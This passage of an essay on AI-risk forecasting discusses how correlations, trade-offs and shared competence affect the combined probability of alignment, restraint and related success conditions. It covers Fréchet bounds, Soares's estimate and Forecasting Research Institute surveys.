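Outside funding works similarly. A donor who pays for alignment research improves A but leaves governments as competent as they were, so the side effect on restraint is −*d*, whatever the correlation across possible worlds. The research may still be worth funding for its direct benefit. If the donor could instead raise competence itself by one unit, perhaps by helping regulators hire technical staff, alignment would improve by 0.7 and restraint by 0.49 when *d* is 0.3. However, nobody knows what a unit of competence costs, and it is probably much harder to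 buy than research.

### How negative the correlations can be

Two conditions can be perfectly negatively correlated, but a longer list cannot have strong negative correlations throughout. If B tends to fail when A holds, and a third condition tends to fail when B holds, then the third tends to hold along with A. The exact limit comes from adding up the scores. If *n* scores each have a variance of 1 and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is n + n(n − 1)ρ. A variance cannot be negative, so

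ρ ≥ −1/(n − 1)

The average correlation between pairs of conditions can't be lower than −0.25 for five conditions or about −0.05 for 20. Positive correlations have no such limit, since all the conditions could hold or fail together.

The limit on negative correlation can be tighter for conditions that either hold or fail. Pinelis (2022), in *What Intraclass Covariance Structures Can Symmetric Bernoulli Random Variables Have?*, shows that for an odd number n of conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding, the limit is −1/n, or −0.20 for five conditions. At that limit, either two or three of the five hold every time, so all five never hold together.

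These limits apply when every pair has the same correlation. A single condition can still trade off strongly with the rest. For example, working alignment could correlate at −0.6 with each of the four other scores if those four correlated with one another at about +0.15 or more.

Two conditions that are each likely to hold also can't have a strong negative correlation. According to *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017), if each has probability *p* of at least 50%, their lowest possible correlation is −(1 − p)/p. When *p* is 90%, this is about −0.11. Each condition then fails 10% of the time, so even if they never fail together, the probability that both hold is 80%, compared with 81% if they are independent.

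A forecaster who knows nothing about the correlations can still calculate the range in which the overall probability must lie. The chance that all the conditions hold is at least one minus the sum of their separate chances of failure, and at most the chance of the least likely condition. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, credit the lower limit to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and people often call the two limits the *Fréchet bounds*. The table gives them for several lists.

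| Conditions | Lowest chance that all hold | If independent | Highest chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| Seven at 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| Five at 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| Five at 50% | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| Seven at 50% | 0% | 0.8% | 50% |

If five conditions each have a 90% chance of being met, negative dependence can lower the estimate that all are met by at most 9 percentage points compared with assuming independence, while positive dependence can raise it by up to 31. For seven conditions at 50% each, the limits are less than one point down and 49 points up. With five conditions, negative dependence can lower the estimate most when each has an 80% chance, because it could then reduce the estimate from 33% to zero.

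Checking the conditions two at a time is not enough to find the probability that all of them hold. Suppose a government has enough money and attention to secure any two of alignment, adoption and restrained competition, but never all three. It secures none of them a quarter of the time, and each of the three possible pairs a quarter of the time. Each condition then holds half the time and each pair holds a quarter of the time, as if the conditions were independent. A forecaster who tested every pair would find no correlation and estimate a 12.5% chance that all three hold, when the actual chance is zero.

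The error is smaller when the conditions are likely. If five conditions each have a 90% chance of holding and every pair is independent, the chance that all five hold is at least 54%, by a formula that Ramachandra and Natarajan prove. If the five are mutually independent, that chance is 59%.

### Long lists and Soares's floor

When a list has many unlikely conditions, multiplying their probabilities already gives an estimate close to zero, so trade-offs can't lower it much further. They matter mainly because they can cancel the increase from shared competence.

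Suppose there are seven conditions, and that half of the possible worlds are competent. A competent world meets each condition 80% of the time and an incompetent one 20% of the time, so each condition has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying the seven overall chances gives 0.8%, but the true chance of meeting all of them is about 10.5%, nearly all of it from competent worlds. Suppose a trade-off then lowers a competent world's chance of meeting each later condition from 80% to 70% once it has met the first. The chance of meeting all seven falls to 4.7%, which cancels about 60% of the increase from shared competence. If the later chances fall to 60%, the result is 1.9%. At 50%, it is 0.6%, slightly less than the 0.8% from multiplying the original overall chances.

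Trade-offs matter most in competent worlds, because an incompetent world in this example has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of meeting all seven conditions anyway.

Trade-offs can lower the floor that Soares put under his estimate, which is the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. In the earlier version, humanity has a 10% chance of being competent, and a competent humanity meets each of five conditions 95% of the time, so the overall chance of success is about 8%. If trade-offs only rearranged the failures so that no two ever happened together, a competent world would succeed 75% of the time instead of 77%, and the floor would hardly change. But trade-offs can also make failures more common. If each success lowers the chance of the next by 5 points, from 95% for the first condition to 75% for the fifth, a competent world meets all five only 44% of the time, and the overall chance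 falls to about 4.4%.

A longer list of conditions is more vulnerable to trade-offs. With 20 conditions, each 95% likely in a competent world, that world succeeds 36% of the time if the conditions are independent. If failures never coincided, its chance of success could fall to zero. The floor of about 4% would then disappear, even though each condition was still 95% likely.

Soares could reply that real competence includes foreseeing trade-offs. A competent government might pass a speed limit before a breakthrough in alignment made it unpopular, or set up hidden tests of its inspectors before a decade without incidents made them less vigilant. The trade-off would then be weaker in the competent worlds that supply the floor. But it could also be stronger there, because competent societies have more restraint and vigilance to lose. If that effect is larger, the floor is lower than a forecaster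 would guess from how well competent societies handle each problem separately.

### Estimating the two effects separately

Comparisons between countries or companies mainly reveal the effect of competence, because some are more competent than others. Changes within one country or company can reveal the trade-off, because its general competence usually changes slowly. Suppose companies that score one unit higher on alignment also score 0.19 higher on restraint, but when a company's own alignment improves by one unit, its restraint falls by 0.3. That fall is the trade-off. The 0.19 is the effect of shared competence minus the trade-off, so shared competence must account for 0.19 + 0.3, or 0.49.

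The banking data that Danielsson and colleagues collected show a similar contrast. Countries with better institutions had fewer crises, but within a country, crises were more common after unusually calm periods. The studies of COVID-19 preparedness compared countries, so they provide evidence about competence but almost none about trade-offs.

Changes within a company can still mislead. An incident may frighten managers into both improving alignment and slowing down, as happened at OpenAI in 2026, and the two would then seem to support each other. A new chief executive might also improve both. A pause can also cause better alignment, rather than result from it, by giving researchers more time to work on it. The cleanest test would be an alignment improvement that came from outside the company, such as a method someone else published, especially if some companies could use it months before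 others.

Having only six companies is also a problem, because the correlation between two scores would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, far above the values in the examples. Monthly records from each company would provide many more observations of changes over time, so researchers might be able to measure the trade-off before they could measure the effect of competence. But those records would be less informative than their number suggests, because the same news reaches every company at once.

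### What forecasters have estimated

Where data are missing, researchers can ask forecasters for conditional probabilities, but no one seems to have published forecasts of how meeting one success condition would change the chance of meeting another. The closest work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. For a selection of these, eight superforecasters and four to six experts per question estimated how likely each event was and how it would change the risk. The superforecasters were mostly skeptical about extinction, with an average estimate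 of 0.25%, while the experts averaged 17%. In the table, a figure above 1 means the event would raise a person's estimate.

| Event | Superforecasters' risk multiplied by | Experts' risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions fail by 2050 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| An AI arms race, or intense private competition, by 2030 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| High AI investment with little safety by 2070 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

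The first row appears to count against the common-cause view, which implies that failing institutions should raise the risk, but it is weak evidence either way. Only 14 people answered, and the question defined failure by rough measures of a society's ability to handle AI: a dramatic fall in American charitable giving, a dramatic rise in corruption in the United States or Europe, or a dramatic spread of autocracy. Such a decline might also slow AI development. The last row describes a world with high spending on computing power, agreement among experts that alignment is very hard, and politicians who pay too little attention to safety. The experts thought this combination very dangerous, but the question bundled the failures together, so their answers do not show whether one makes another more likely.

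In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters judged all 16 combinations of four warning signs. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.94%. It rose to 6.21% if extinction-level pathogens became feasible and AI killed more than a million people without an effective response. The risk was 10.7 times their usual estimate if all four signs appeared, and 0.3 times that estimate if none did. This method could reveal correlations between success conditions, because each forecaster has to give a probability to every combination. Five conditions would produce 32 combinations, which would be tedious but possible to judge.

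The institute's two studies gave opposite results on warning shots, which are incidents that reveal a danger before it becomes catastrophic. In *Conditional Trees*, five experts thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if AI systems had shut many people out of voting, banking or housing by 2030. In an earlier study, a largely overlapping group of worried participants thought a series of incidents with many deaths or great damage would make catastrophe *less* likely. When a reader asked about this, the researchers pointed to the tiny samples and the different kinds of incident. They also agreed with the reader that a warning shot could lower the risk by making leaders take it seriously. An incident is evidence that the world is dangerous, but it may also prompt restraint, so its net effect on a forecast depends on which effect is stronger.

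The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes that earlier study, which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks in 2023. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, and three of them said one reason was that policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. In their view, a frightening advance had helped produce a response. The participants gave conditional forecasts for many separate events, but the researchers write that "we do not know how correlated each question is," so they cannot say how several events together would change anyone's mind.

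According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, superforecasters who judged the six premises of his argument for catastrophe gave a 1% chance that all six are true by 2070. Asked more directly, they gave a 6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. They thought AGI by 2070 was 40% likely, so their answers imply an overall chance of at least 2.4%. The later deadline may explain why this is higher than 1%, but Yudkowsky would also expect people to give a lower estimate when they split an event into stages.

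Averaging forecasts condition by condition can also give the wrong overall estimate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of five conditions a 90% chance, another gives each 10%, and both consider the conditions independent. Averaging their answers gives 50% for each condition, and multiplying these averages gives a 3% chance that all five hold. Someone who trusts the two equally should instead average their overall estimates, 59% and nearly zero, which gives about 30%. Not knowing which forecaster is right has the same effect as not knowing whether the world is competent. Real forecasters differ in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants in its 2022 tournament who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear disasters. This may reflect their general pessimism more than any link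 between the dangers.

Larger studies are possible. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe various harms would be over five years under two scenarios, and 214 completed all three rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that would suit conditional questions, in which experts answer alone, discuss their reasons with one another and with superforecasters, and then revise their answers. Suitable experts may be hard to find, though. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants thought that very few people know both a particular risk and AI development well. Some hoped that language models could stand in for these experts, but others worried that nobody had shown this to work for such questions.

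Until somebody collects better estimates, it may be more honest to report a range than a single figure. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* makes a similar argument, using a die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, which a single number would not show. Similarly, a forecaster who gives each of five conditions a 90% chance, but has no view on how they are related, could report a 50% to 90% chance of meeting them all.

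Forecasters could narrow that range by answering three questions about each pair of conditions. For restrained competition and a working alignment method, they would estimate how likely restrained competition is overall, how likely it is if researchers find a working method, and how likely it is if they find one by pure luck. Answers of 50%, 58% and 38% would match the second row of this section's first table, where a positive correlation hides a trade-off.
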